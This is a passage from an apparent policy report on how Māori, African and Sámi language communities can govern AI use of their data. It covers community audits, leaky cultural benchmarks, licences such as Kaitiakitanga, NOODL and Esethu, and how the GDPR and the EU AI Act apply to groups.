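Zhao and colleagues gave each teacher a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop, and Uzor and colleagues say they compensated their contributors fairly. Neither arrangement would cover a permanent audit. Suppose 200 teachers each flag two outputs a week, and an experienced member of the community needs ten minutes to review each one. The reviews would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. Most of this work would fall on the few people with the deepest knowledge, who probably already get many requests for help. Without pay, the community would be doing free quality control for companies that sell the product.

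### Tests that give away their answers

A test of cultural knowledge usually contains that knowledge. Uzor and colleagues plan to release CAB-Igbo publicly, which makes sense for proverbs and etiquette that Igbo speakers discuss openly but would be a bad idea for a restricted ceremony. Keeping a benchmark private, as Te Hiku does with Te Taumata, is safer but rules out testing models that run only on a company's servers.

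Open questions reveal less of a community's knowledge than multiple-choice ones, which include the correct answer among the options. An elder could ask a chatbot to describe a funeral and compare the reply with what she knows, without writing down her own version. But even an open question can reveal that such knowledge exists.

Most benchmarks also treat a correct answer as a success. If a community restricts the knowledge being tested, a correct answer means that someone has leaked it, and the community would want the model to fail. A benchmark would need to mark such questions separately, but doing so would create a list of the community's secrets.

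### Whether governance should come before measurement

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, raise a more basic objection to tests built on lists of harms. They argue that a model's social effects depend on where and how people use it, so nobody can determine them by examining the model alone. The pineapple puzzle, for example, would be harmless in an Ohio classroom.

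Some effects arguably have no common scale. When a test shows that a model performs badly in an Indigenous language, developers may want to collect more recordings, but some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities care more about how they pass on their knowledge than about wider access to language technology. No formula can determine how many percentage points of accuracy would justify losing control over an elder's recordings. Developers who list poor accuracy and loss of control together as harms tend to make that tradeoff themselves, although the decision belongs to the community.

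Whoever writes a test's list of harms decides which harms count, and this power grows as the test becomes standard. Berman and colleagues therefore argue that representative bodies that can hold developers to account should come first and that tests should serve them, but they give no practical plan for creating these bodies.

The usual reply is that a governing body needs evidence. For example, a school board deciding whether to allow a chatbot should know that the chatbot confuses the stories about Māui. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents the Singapore exercise as a case study. It notes that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks, and argues that working with a public body makes such testing serve the public better. Berman and colleagues themselves accept that taxonomies and tests can help a body that already exists.

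Measurement can also use several scales instead of one. DisaBench gives each prompt separate severity ratings for the urgency of a response, the legal consequences and the harm to a person. A community could receive these ratings without a total and decide for itself which matters most.

The objection is strongest where testing can do damage. Before anyone writes a question about restricted knowledge, the people concerned should decide who may see it, who keeps the answers and who can stop publication. A tribe with a council can settle these points. The case for waiting is much weaker when the material is already public and no representative body exists. Igbo has thirty million speakers and no single institution that could approve a benchmark for all of them. Without CAB-Igbo's open questions, GPT-4o mini's score of 87 per cent would have seemed to show understanding.

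## Licences and guardianship for Māori and African language data

An audit can find harm only after a developer has trained a model. Some communities that hold recordings or text in their own languages try to act earlier by writing licences that set terms for using this material. A licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful, so its force depends on what makes unlicensed use unlawful.

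If a licence rests on copyright, the owner can object to anyone who copies the work without permission, whereas a contract lets the owner object only to people who agreed to it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, add other possible grounds, such as data protection law, trade secrets and technical locks. A community can also attach a notice stating its wishes, but this gives it no legal claim against people who ignore them.

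### Te Hiku's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media collected its first Māori speech data under kaitiakitanga, a Māori concept of guardianship in which a holder has duties to a treasure and its people rather than ownership of it. It promised contributors, "We look after it, but you still own your audio", as Te Mihinga recalled in MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Within ten days, about 2,500 people had contributed 310 hours of speech.

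Te Hiku Media later wrote the idea into its Kaitiakitanga licence, which has different versions for different products. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a speech recognition service for uploaded recordings. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other programs use Te Hiku's speech tools. A third version covers Rongo, a pronunciation app.

Te Hiku remains the guardian of its tools and grants access as it sees fit, following tikanga (Māori customs and protocols). It can also change the licence, which it calls "a living license". Unlike users of an ordinary open licence, applicants therefore can't know in advance exactly what Te Hiku will allow.

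Te Hiku may let people use the Papa Reo interface if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that they may not use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech), or anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement to these terms, so this version is a contract. The ban on building corpora is specific enough for a court to apply, but the ban on uses inconsistent with the principles could lead to long arguments.

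People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether to share them within their organisation. The Rongo app processes recordings on the user's device, and Te Hiku Media receives them only if the user chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the shared recordings and of the scores the app gave them. It may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revitalisation of te reo Māori.

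Te Hiku extends its guardianship to models made from its data and to tools made from those models. It also treats any attempt to use Kaituhi, its transcription program, to build Māori datasets or language models as a violation. Without this rule, a company could use Kaituhi to transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio and then train a rival model on the transcripts. But if a customer broke the agreement and passed the transcripts to someone else, Te Hiku would have a contract claim only against the customer.

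**Benefit to Māori.** *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes the licence as allowing use of the data only for the benefit of Māori. The licence's three versions are less definite. They list revitalising the language and a positive future for Indigenous peoples as aims, but set no fee or share of revenue. The expected benefit comes from Te Hiku keeping control of the data. Te Hiku reasons that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from freely available data, so opening it would mainly help outsiders.

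Other communities need Te Hiku's approval even to reuse the text of the licence. This is consistent with guardianship, but it has probably slowed the licence's spread. Te Hiku Media wrote in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (October 2023) that interest was growing but its team was too small to answer every request, and that it would give priority to Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting them.

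Te Hiku turned down technology companies that tried to buy the rights to its data, according to Gazibara in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. This is the best evidence that Te Hiku means what it wrote. It didn't need a licence to refuse, since an owner can always decline to sell. The licence matters more when Te Hiku gives people access to the data.

### What an ordinary open licence permits

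Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences, has one for New Zealand that lets anyone in the world edit, translate and distribute a work as long as they credit its author. Using the work counts as accepting the terms, so nobody signs anything. A copyright owner can still object to a stranger who leaves out the credit. An open licence therefore applies to more people than Te Hiku's contract but requires much less of them. With CC0, another Creative Commons tool, owners give up their rights as far as the law allows, so users don't have to give credit.

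Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, released MasakhaNER, a collection of text in which people have labelled names and places, under the attribution licence. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports that large language models have since been trained on it, but that people can reach the linguistic knowledge in those models only through commercial services. The paper describes an attempt to recover some of that knowledge by prompting models for usable text in Hausa and Fongbe. The training did not break the licence, but African researchers now depend on foreign companies for a product that their community's work helped build.

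Creative Commons accepts that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse once material is open. It adds that funders often require an attribution licence or CC0, so the researchers who create a dataset may have no choice. Okorie, who ran workshops on licensing, found that many people in language technology used open licences without fully knowing what they allowed.

### Different terms for Nairobi and California

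Okorie and Omino argue that it is unfair to give the same licence terms to users with very different resources. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can both download an open Swahili dataset, but only the company has the computers and staff to turn it into a product within months. In 2024 the two lawyers and their collaborators wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which divides users by location.

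*NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes the NOODL licence, which sets different terms for users in developing and high-income countries. Users in developing countries, defined as any country that the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income, must credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users elsewhere must also provide a benefit before using the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, and may ask for computing time, training or a part in developing the product instead of money. NOODL has no general ban on commercial use.

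The World Bank's classification gives some odd results. Tarkowski points out that Chinese AI companies have no extra obligations. Because the obligations depend on where the user is located, a Kenyan volunteer living in London presumably has them, and an American company might be able to avoid them by downloading the data through an office in Nairobi.

NOODL relies on copyright and similar rights for its basic permissions, and on an agreement between provider and user for the benefit. If a company in California took the data without agreeing to anything, the provider could still sue for unlicensed copying, as long as the law where it sued protected the dataset and had no exception for model training. But it would be hard to sue for the benefit, because the two sides never agreed on what it was.

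The first dataset under NOODL contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence at workshops. In April 2026 Tarkowski wrote that no other dataset used NOODL, but a collection of South African terminology also uses it. He calls NOODL an experiment, wants clearer examples of benefit-sharing, and leaves open what communities could do if a company broke the terms. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the licence's development, commissioned his report, so these reservations deserve some weight.

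### Fees that pay for more recordings

Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, based its Esethu licence partly on NOODL, but the Esethu licence distinguishes African users from those in the rest of the world. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence's two parts. The first, which rests on copyright, lets anyone use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. The second requires commercial users to sign a separate contract and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African entities.

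To count as African, a company must be registered and headquartered in an African country or, if it operates elsewhere, have Africans as its largest shareholders. An American firm's Nairobi office would not normally qualify, so this definition closes the loophole that NOODL seems to leave.

All income from the fees must go towards creating more data in isiXhosa or another African language. The first dataset has ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that it could grow to 893 hours in a year. They start with monthly revenue of 1 per cent of the original cost and let it rise by 20 per cent each quarter. On those figures, revenue over the year would be

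3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16 per cent

of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, that would buy less than two more hours of recordings. The rule on spending is still a good one, because it stops the fees from disappearing into a company's accounts, but the projection shouldn't persuade anyone that the dataset will pay for its own growth.

Rajab and colleagues want native speakers to retain ownership of the data, but its curators are the stewards. About eight million people speak isiXhosa as a first language, and the eight who read aloud for the dataset can't represent them. It would be fairer to say that the curators have promised to spend the money on the speakers' language.

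### Labels, and a marketplace with custom terms

A community can't use a copyright licence to control material if it doesn't own the copyright. When an anthropologist records a ceremony, the copyright often belongs to the anthropologist or the museum that employed them. Local Contexts, an initiative that works with Indigenous communities on cultural heritage, began developing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008. According to its *TK Licenses*, it found that its partners' most urgent problem was material whose copyright other people held.

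It now offers labels that a community can attach to such material to explain where it came from and how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have put labels on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 held by the Library of Congress. A related set of ten labels covers biological data. These can show, for example, that a community has conditions for consent, that it is open to commercial proposals, or that several communities have rights in the same material. Kukutai reports that three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national biodiversity database.

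The labels are notices that nobody is legally required to follow. They work when a librarian or researcher wants to do the right thing but doesn't know how. A crawler's operator may never see them, and the crawler may not save them with the text.

The Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, is an online marketplace where communities offer datasets on terms they write themselves. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that some restrict use to their own region, others restrict it to research, and some accept any commercial user except the technology giants. The contract is between the provider and whoever downloads the data. Under Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025), Mozilla isn't a party to it and has no duty to monitor or enforce it, though it can close the account of a user who breaks Mozilla's own rules.

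Those terms leave a good deal of risk with the provider, which:

- promises that it already has every necessary right and consent;
- must cover Mozilla's costs if a dispute with a user draws Mozilla in;
- gives Mozilla exclusive hosting of any dataset it stores there, unless it opts out;
- gives up the right to join a class action against Mozilla and must settle most disputes through individual arbitration.

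A small language committee could easily agree to all these terms without consulting a lawyer. The last condition is awkward for a platform that serves communities, because several communities with the same complaint couldn't take it to court together.

Mozilla Foundation promised providers the whole fee for their data, with buyers paying 5 per cent on top, but the platform didn't yet handle payments, according to its November 2025 terms. Mozilla also lists technical protections, including identity checks, deliberate delays and watermarks. Watermarks could help a provider prove that a leaked copy came from a particular customer. The platform's founder told Entrepreneur, in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that binding contracts, take-downs and vigilant users don't eliminate the risk of bad actors.

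| Terms | Main legal form | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence (Papa Reo interface) | Signed contract | The person or company that signed |
| Creative Commons attribution licence | Copyright | Anyone who needs permission to copy the work |
| NOODL | Copyright, plus an agreed benefit from users in high-income countries | Anyone who needs permission, but the benefit only once both sides agree on it |
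| Esethu | Copyright for research, contract for commerce | Anyone who needs permission, and commercial users who sign |
| Local Contexts labels | Notice | Nobody |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The provider's own licence, plus platform terms | Whoever downloads the data through the platform |

### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

ChatGPT can write fluent te reo Māori, but in the standard form that schools and national television use. Te Hiku had already made a good synthetic voice with a distinctly northern accent, but Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, wanted young people from his own region to hear computers speak their dialect. Keegan said in the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) that learning from other dialects is better than nothing, but that young people connect more closely with their own.

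Keegan and a master's student, Kingsley Eng, recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher of the language. She first read 4.5 hours of passages from books. They then added sentences and rare words from a list by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. After cleaning, the recordings totalled 7 hours and 45 minutes, whereas developers usually want hundreds of hours.

Two choices helped them manage with so little. They converted each text into symbols for its sounds before training, using rules they adapted from a free program, so the model didn't have to learn from scratch that "wh" usually sounds like "f". This also helps with vowel length, which distinguishes *keke* ("cake") from *kēkē* ("armpit"). They also tried three free model designs and picked Piper, which gave the best results. It can run offline, so the people who control the voice can use it without sending anything to a technology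 company.

The voice's word error rate of 6.78 per cent compares the text it was given with a listener's or program's transcript of its speech, so it depends on the transcriber as well as the voice. The rate doesn't measure whether the dialect is right, since a clear northern voice might have scored just as well.

The listening test comes closer. Keegan and Eng played human and synthetic speech to 68 fluent speakers, who correctly told which was which 65 per cent of the time. If they heard equal amounts of each, guessing would have given 50 per cent, and recognising 30 per cent of the clips and guessing the rest would have given 65. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, and even a few of them got it wrong. A professional evaluator also rated the voice's pronunciation and naturalness. None of this directly tests whether people from Waikato hear the voice as one of their own, although the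 relatives would probably have noticed if it didn't sound that way.

Google paid for some of the work with an unsolicited gift, part of which went to pay Katipa. The gift came without conditions or any claim to ownership. The amount is confidential, but the university called it substantial. Keegan was grateful but said Māori couldn't rely on a large international company to save their language. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing.

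### Who decides for a shared language

Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. Keegan hasn't released the model publicly. In May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thinks they should be its guardians, not the university.

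Katipa could consent to the recordings and to a machine that imitates her, and it would be wrong for any tribe to consent on her behalf. But her voice is valuable partly because she speaks as people in the region do, and the iwi have a good claim to a say in how others use that shared way of speaking. Their claim over te reo as a whole is much weaker, because many other tribes also speak it.

Suppose two of the three guardians, Waikato and Maniapoto, want to let a bank use the voice on its telephone line, and Raukawa objects. Giving every iwi a veto may leave the voice unused, but if two can overrule the third, Raukawa may hear a relative's voice selling loans. One sensible arrangement would require all three to agree before anyone releases the model itself, because a release can't be undone, but only two to approve a particular use that they could later stop. Katipa, and her family after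 her death, should be able to refuse any use that makes her seem to say something she wouldn't have said.

Keegan's long-term plan would avoid some of these problems. He hopes for separate Maniapoto and Tūhoe language models, each controlled by the people whose speech it was trained on, instead of one model for all Māori. Each iwi would then decide only for itself. However, a language model needs far more text than a voice needs recordings, and a small iwi may not have enough without borrowing from its neighbours, which would raise the question of shared permission again.

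*Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, July 2026) reported that Google had worked with a national body, Te Taura Whiri (the Māori Language Commission), to improve how its maps pronounce place names. The commission will be the first guardian of the list of Māori words behind the voice, and Google plans to establish a wider group of custodians later, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. This arrangement seems reasonable for place names, which are already public on road signs. It would be a poor model for elders' recordings, because the commission is a state body and no iwi gave it authority over such recordings.

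Te Kāhui Raraunga, the national data body of iwi (tribal) leaders, published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI in October 2025 and urged government agencies to adopt it, as RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported. Its mandate comes from those leaders, and the vast majority of Māori name at least one iwi in the census. People who name no iwi, or who have little to do with their iwi's leaders, also speak the language but are less well represented.

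African languages raise the same question for larger numbers of speakers. Digital Watch's *New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a session at which Omino distinguished language communities, who keep a language alive, from data communities, who create datasets in it. The people at the Dholuo workshops belonged to both, but they had authority only over the dataset they had made. Nobody asked the other five million speakers, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Licensing a dataset requires a much smaller mandate than setting rules for a language, and most of these licences are easier to defend if their writers claim authority only over the dataset.

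### Institutions for more than one community

Few communities can afford a lawyer, a secure server and somebody to answer requests. One proposal is a data commons, in which several groups share rules for their data and an institution that manages access to it. Tarkowski's organisation, Open Future, has published six principles for data commons, including sharing as much as possible, with restrictions where necessary. Tarkowski thinks NOODL also needs a trusted institution to manage access and make sure users keep their promises.

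BigScience, the international research project that trained the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022, drew up an early plan of this kind. Separate organisations would host data in their own regions, and a shared body would write common rules and standard agreements between the hosts and model developers. A Māori archive could then stay in New Zealand under local control while still using contracts that developers already knew. But a copied dataset would be no easier to recover from a developer under a standard agreement than under a custom one.

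Te Kāhui Raraunga already runs a similar platform for statistics, Te Whata, which gives iwi access to government data about their members and lets their information managers add material that outsiders can't see. During the COVID-19 pandemic, iwi used the platform's vaccination figures to choose which neighbourhoods to visit. Āhau, a Māori company, goes further by keeping no central copy of the data. Families record their genealogy on their own devices or their kin group's computer, so the company has no database that a crawler could copy or a court could order it to hand over.

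Neither was designed for training language models, which requires a lot of data in one place. But both show that iwi can run a shared system without handing everything to one owner. For speech, a shared institution could hold the recordings, let approved developers train on its computers, and require them to leave the finished model there.

### Whether restriction leaves small languages worse off

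Advocates of open data have accused NOODL of enclosing a commons. In practice, they argue, every condition discourages somebody. A student who wants to build a Dholuo spelling checker in her spare time may give up if she has to negotiate first, while the companies the licence was meant to stop crawl whatever is online and ignore the terms.

Having many licences also makes datasets hard to combine. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) analyses this problem for African corpora. Suppose a developer adapts the Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings into a single dataset. NOODL requires adapted versions to carry NOODL, and the open part of Esethu requires them to carry its Creative Commons licence, which forbids commercial use. The developer probably can't publish the combined dataset without permission from at least one of the licensors. This is a bigger problem for a language with ten hours of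 recorded speech than for English, because its developers have a greater need for data from related languages.

Omino replies that the communities she works with aren't refusing to share, but find that openness as it now exists "is actually harming them". There is also some evidence that a suitable licence, even a restrictive one, can increase sharing. Researchers in Namibia's Oshiwambo language project created more than 5,000 translated sentences but did not release them, even though a free open licence was available, because no licence existed that would benefit the people who had made the translations.

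The uptake of the Mozilla Data Collective suggests that others feel the same way. The Mozilla Foundation reports that the platform has more than 190 vetted organisations and over 600 datasets. Some of these datasets would surely have appeared elsewhere under open licences, so the numbers don't measure how much new sharing the platform caused. It would help if Mozilla asked each provider what it would have done without the platform.

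Restricted data can still improve tools. Rajab and colleagues used their isiXhosa recordings to fine-tune Meta's speech recogniser, which cut its word error rate from 35.6 to 31 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. The experiment also depended on a model that Meta had built from widely collected data, which somewhat supports the case for openness. A community can restrict its own data and still benefit from data that companies collected from others without permission. Te Hiku avoided benefiting in this way by declining to use the version of Whisper it had fine-tuned.

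Scrapers are a harder problem. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* notes that nobody knows whether a share-alike duty on training data extends to a model's outputs, and that individual creators lack the resources to track violations. No court has yet issued a well-known judgment against a company for ignoring one of the new licences. Until one does, a community gets most of its protection from keeping recordings off the open web and giving copies only to people who have signed for them. For this practical reason, Amber Craig's advice, reported by Hill, that Māori data should stay in Māori hands is sound even if one rejects her comparison between AI companies and colonial claims to land.

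A community can set different terms for different kinds of data. It loses little by opening its word lists, spelling rules and public notices, which a student needs to build a spelling checker. Elders' stories and recordings of named people justify the extra work of a signed contract. Te Hiku, Lelapa and the Dholuo workshops each chose one set of terms for a whole product or dataset, but a broadcaster could reasonably publish its weather forecasts under an open licence and keep its interviews in a restricted archive.

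## European data protection, copyright and AI law applied to groups

A community without a contract with a developer has to rely on general law. In the European Union, the main texts are the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2019 copyright directive, the 2024 AI Act, and a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on Sámi texts without the agreement of a Sámi association in Finland. The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia. The chatbot describes Sámi life as little more than reindeer and tents. The association wants the company to ask permission and to correct the portrayal.

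Northern Sámi texts are easy to obtain. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) describes how researchers gathered them for a model of the languages of Norway. They used a multilingual collection and the free part of SIKOR, a corpus from the Sámi language technology groups Giellatekno and Divvun. They also crawled the web, starting from links on the Sámi Wikipedia and skipping sites that disallowed crawling, which yielded about 13 million words. A company could do the same without asking any Sámi institution. Such use may be unfair even when a corpus is called "free". *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues, 2024) makes extensive use of the CARE principles and discusses the shortcomings of existing data licences.

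### The GDPR and the people in a corpus

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable natural person. A Sámi newspaper contains plenty of such data. An article about a herder in a village with two herding families may identify the herder even without a name. If it also reveals that the person is Sámi, Article 9 applies, because ethnic origin is a special category of data. A company that processes the article then needs explicit consent or another exception, such as the person having clearly made the information public.

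That herder can ask the company to correct or erase her data (Articles 16 and 17), complain to a data protection authority (Article 77), go to court (Article 79) and claim compensation if she shows that a breach caused her damage (Article 82).

The association has none of these rights in its own name, because a people is not a natural person. The GDPR also doesn't cover anonymous information (recital 26) or information about the dead (recital 27). This leaves out grammar, most place names, a general account of how to mark reindeer calves, and the stories of a narrator who died in 1950. The right to correction doesn't cover the chatbot's portrayal of the Sámi, because a false statement about them in general is not data about any one of them. If the company removed every trace of living individuals before training, the association would have almost no grounds for complaint under the GDPR. Similarly,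 anonymising the Havasupai samples would have left most of that tribe's complaints unresolved.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put individuals' rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), a company must "where appropriate" seek the views of the people in the data or their representatives. A company might therefore consult Sámi people before training a model on their data, but only about risks to them as individuals.

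In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised that an authority could order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, in some cases, the model itself. A well-founded complaint from one Sámi herder about personal data could therefore affect the model more than a complaint from the whole Sámi people about their culture.

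### Complaints on behalf of others

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets individuals authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection, so a language association might first have to change its statutes. An elected Sámi parliament might not qualify because it is a public body. Article 80(2) allows member states to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, but not to claim compensation.

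In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this second option broadly in a case that a German consumer federation brought against Meta. It held that the federation did not have to identify each affected person in advance and that naming a category of people could be enough. But the category must consist of identifiable people whose own data rights may be at risk.

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 offers another route by letting designated organisations sue companies over breaches of listed EU laws that harm consumers' collective interests. The GDPR was on the list from the start. The AI Act amends the directive (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), adding the Act to the list.

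An organisation asking a court to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was negligent (Article 8). This removes Smuha's "threshold problem", where each person's loss is too small to contest. But the directive protects consumers, and a Sámi author whose books were used as training data is not a consumer of the chatbot unless she uses it. A language association would also need Finland to designate it. To sue in another member state, it would need a year's record of public work for consumers, which it is unlikely to have.

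### Who may opt out of text mining

The copyright directive allows text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Under Article 4, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightholder hasn't expressly reserved the use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it.

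Lawyers dispute how far these exceptions cover the training of generative models. The AI Act treats opt-outs as relevant to such training, because Article 53(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting them.

Only a rightholder can opt out, who may be an author, a publisher or, for some databases, the compiler. The association can reserve rights in its own publications, and authors can ask it to act for them, but it can't reserve rights in the Sámi language or a story that anyone may retell. Nobody in Finland has copyright in statutes and official decisions, so nobody can reserve rights in those either. In the crawl for *Small Languages, Big Models*, each website's operator decided whether the crawler could copy it.

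Opting out could make a model's portrayal of a community worse. If a Sámi newspaper opts its archive out of training and a tour operator leaves its website open, an AI company can lawfully train on the tour operator's version of Sámi life.

To win in court, a rightholder must show that the company copied a protected work and that no exception applied, for example because the rightholder had validly reserved their rights. The usual remedies are an injunction and damages. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to measures that Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes as a way to show they have the required copyright policy. One measure is a complaints channel, open only to rightholders and their representatives. Copyright offers no remedy for a shallow portrayal of a community in the model's own words, because it copies nobody's work.

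### AI Act duties in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some parts of the AI Act, but it left the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, with its full enforcement role from 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery reported shortly beforehand.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training data summary | Applies to models released since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
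| Assessment of systemic risks | Same dates |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | Applies; systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Representative actions over breaches | Possible since 27 July 2026 |

**Training data summary.** Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data. The Commission's template asks most companies to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small Sámi sites could easily be left off this list. If a company trained a model on 10 trillion words, the 13 million words of the Sámi crawl would make up about one word in 770,000. The association would learn more from a list of sources by language, which the template doesn't require.

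A company that publishes no summary can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But under Article 89, only companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about it. The association can write to the AI Office, but the office doesn't have to act.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess the impact of certain high-risk systems before using them. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must cover the "natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks of harm to them, among other things. From December 2027, a municipality in Finnish Lapland that wants to grade school essays with AI will therefore have to consider Sámi pupils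 as a group. A tourist office that writes brochures with the same model won't need an assessment, because that use isn't high-risk. The company that trained the model won't need one either, unless it also uses a system that Article 27 covers.

Recital 96 suggests that public bodies and companies could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require this. The public bodies and companies send their assessment results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, not to the group. The July amendments let them reuse parts of a GDPR impact assessment. This saves work, but a GDPR assessment deals with risks to individuals, so a municipality that copies from it may overlook risks to the Sámi as a people.

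Article 85 of the AI Act is the easiest provision for the association to use to complain about a chatbot. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authorities, even if they are neither a victim nor representing one. If the same company made the model and the chatbot, the complaint normally goes to the AI Office. Under the EU's July amendments, the AI Office can respond to these complaints by inspecting premises, demanding access to the system and imposing fines.

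However, the association must identify a rule the company has broken, and no article of the AI Act forbids a shallow account of a people. Even a successful complaint would bring the association no money, because these fines go into the EU budget. It might still benefit from Article 75b, which lets a company under investigation offer commitments that the AI Office can make binding. A promise to consult Sámi institutions could be one such commitment, if it helped remedy an actual breach.

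Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic text in a way that software can detect. This could help protect the written record of a small language, since people building a Sámi corpus could filter out marked pages. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed. But marks on text can disappear when somebody copies or edits it. The article also exempts systems that don't substantially change the meaning of the user's input, and a company might argue that this covers machine translation, the main problem on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

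### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The most ambitious part of the AI Act for groups is its definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce such risks. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed this duty would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

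A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also compile a list of other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and even non-human welfare, but not to minority cultures or languages. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and only those need a full analysis. It must therefore consider discrimination against the Sámi, but it can conclude that this risk is not systemic and needs no further analysis.

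The association would struggle to change that conclusion, because a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small, old model can reduce Sámi life to reindeer just as well as a new one. The association would have a better argument about the written record, because only a very capable model can fill the Sámi web with fluent text that even speakers find hard to distinguish from their own. That damage is difficult to reverse, which the Code counts towards a risk being systemic. But there are fewer than about 100,000 Sámi, and a company may doubt that harm to them amounts to a significant impact on the EU market.

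Civil society groups objected to this approach while the Code was a draft. The third draft put fundamental rights risks on an optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that this came from too narrow a reading of the Act, whose recital 110 mentions harmful bias with risks to "individuals, communities or societies". A joint letter that CDT (2025) published complained that the draft included these risks only for information. The final Code improves on the draft by requiring companies to at least consider these risks, but it keeps the requirement about advanced capabilities.

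The Code also lists optional ways to gather information about a risk, such as community consultations, dialogues with affected stakeholders and community-driven evaluations. A company may use web searches and literature reviews instead, but it must take account of relevant information from the AI Office when it compiles its list of risks. The association's best plan may therefore be to document the chatbot's errors and persuade the AI Office to pass the evidence on to the company. If the company identified a systemic risk and found it unacceptable, it would have to reduce the risk before going ahead, which might mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

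The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Recital 41 of the July amendments describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

### Whether European law already protects groups

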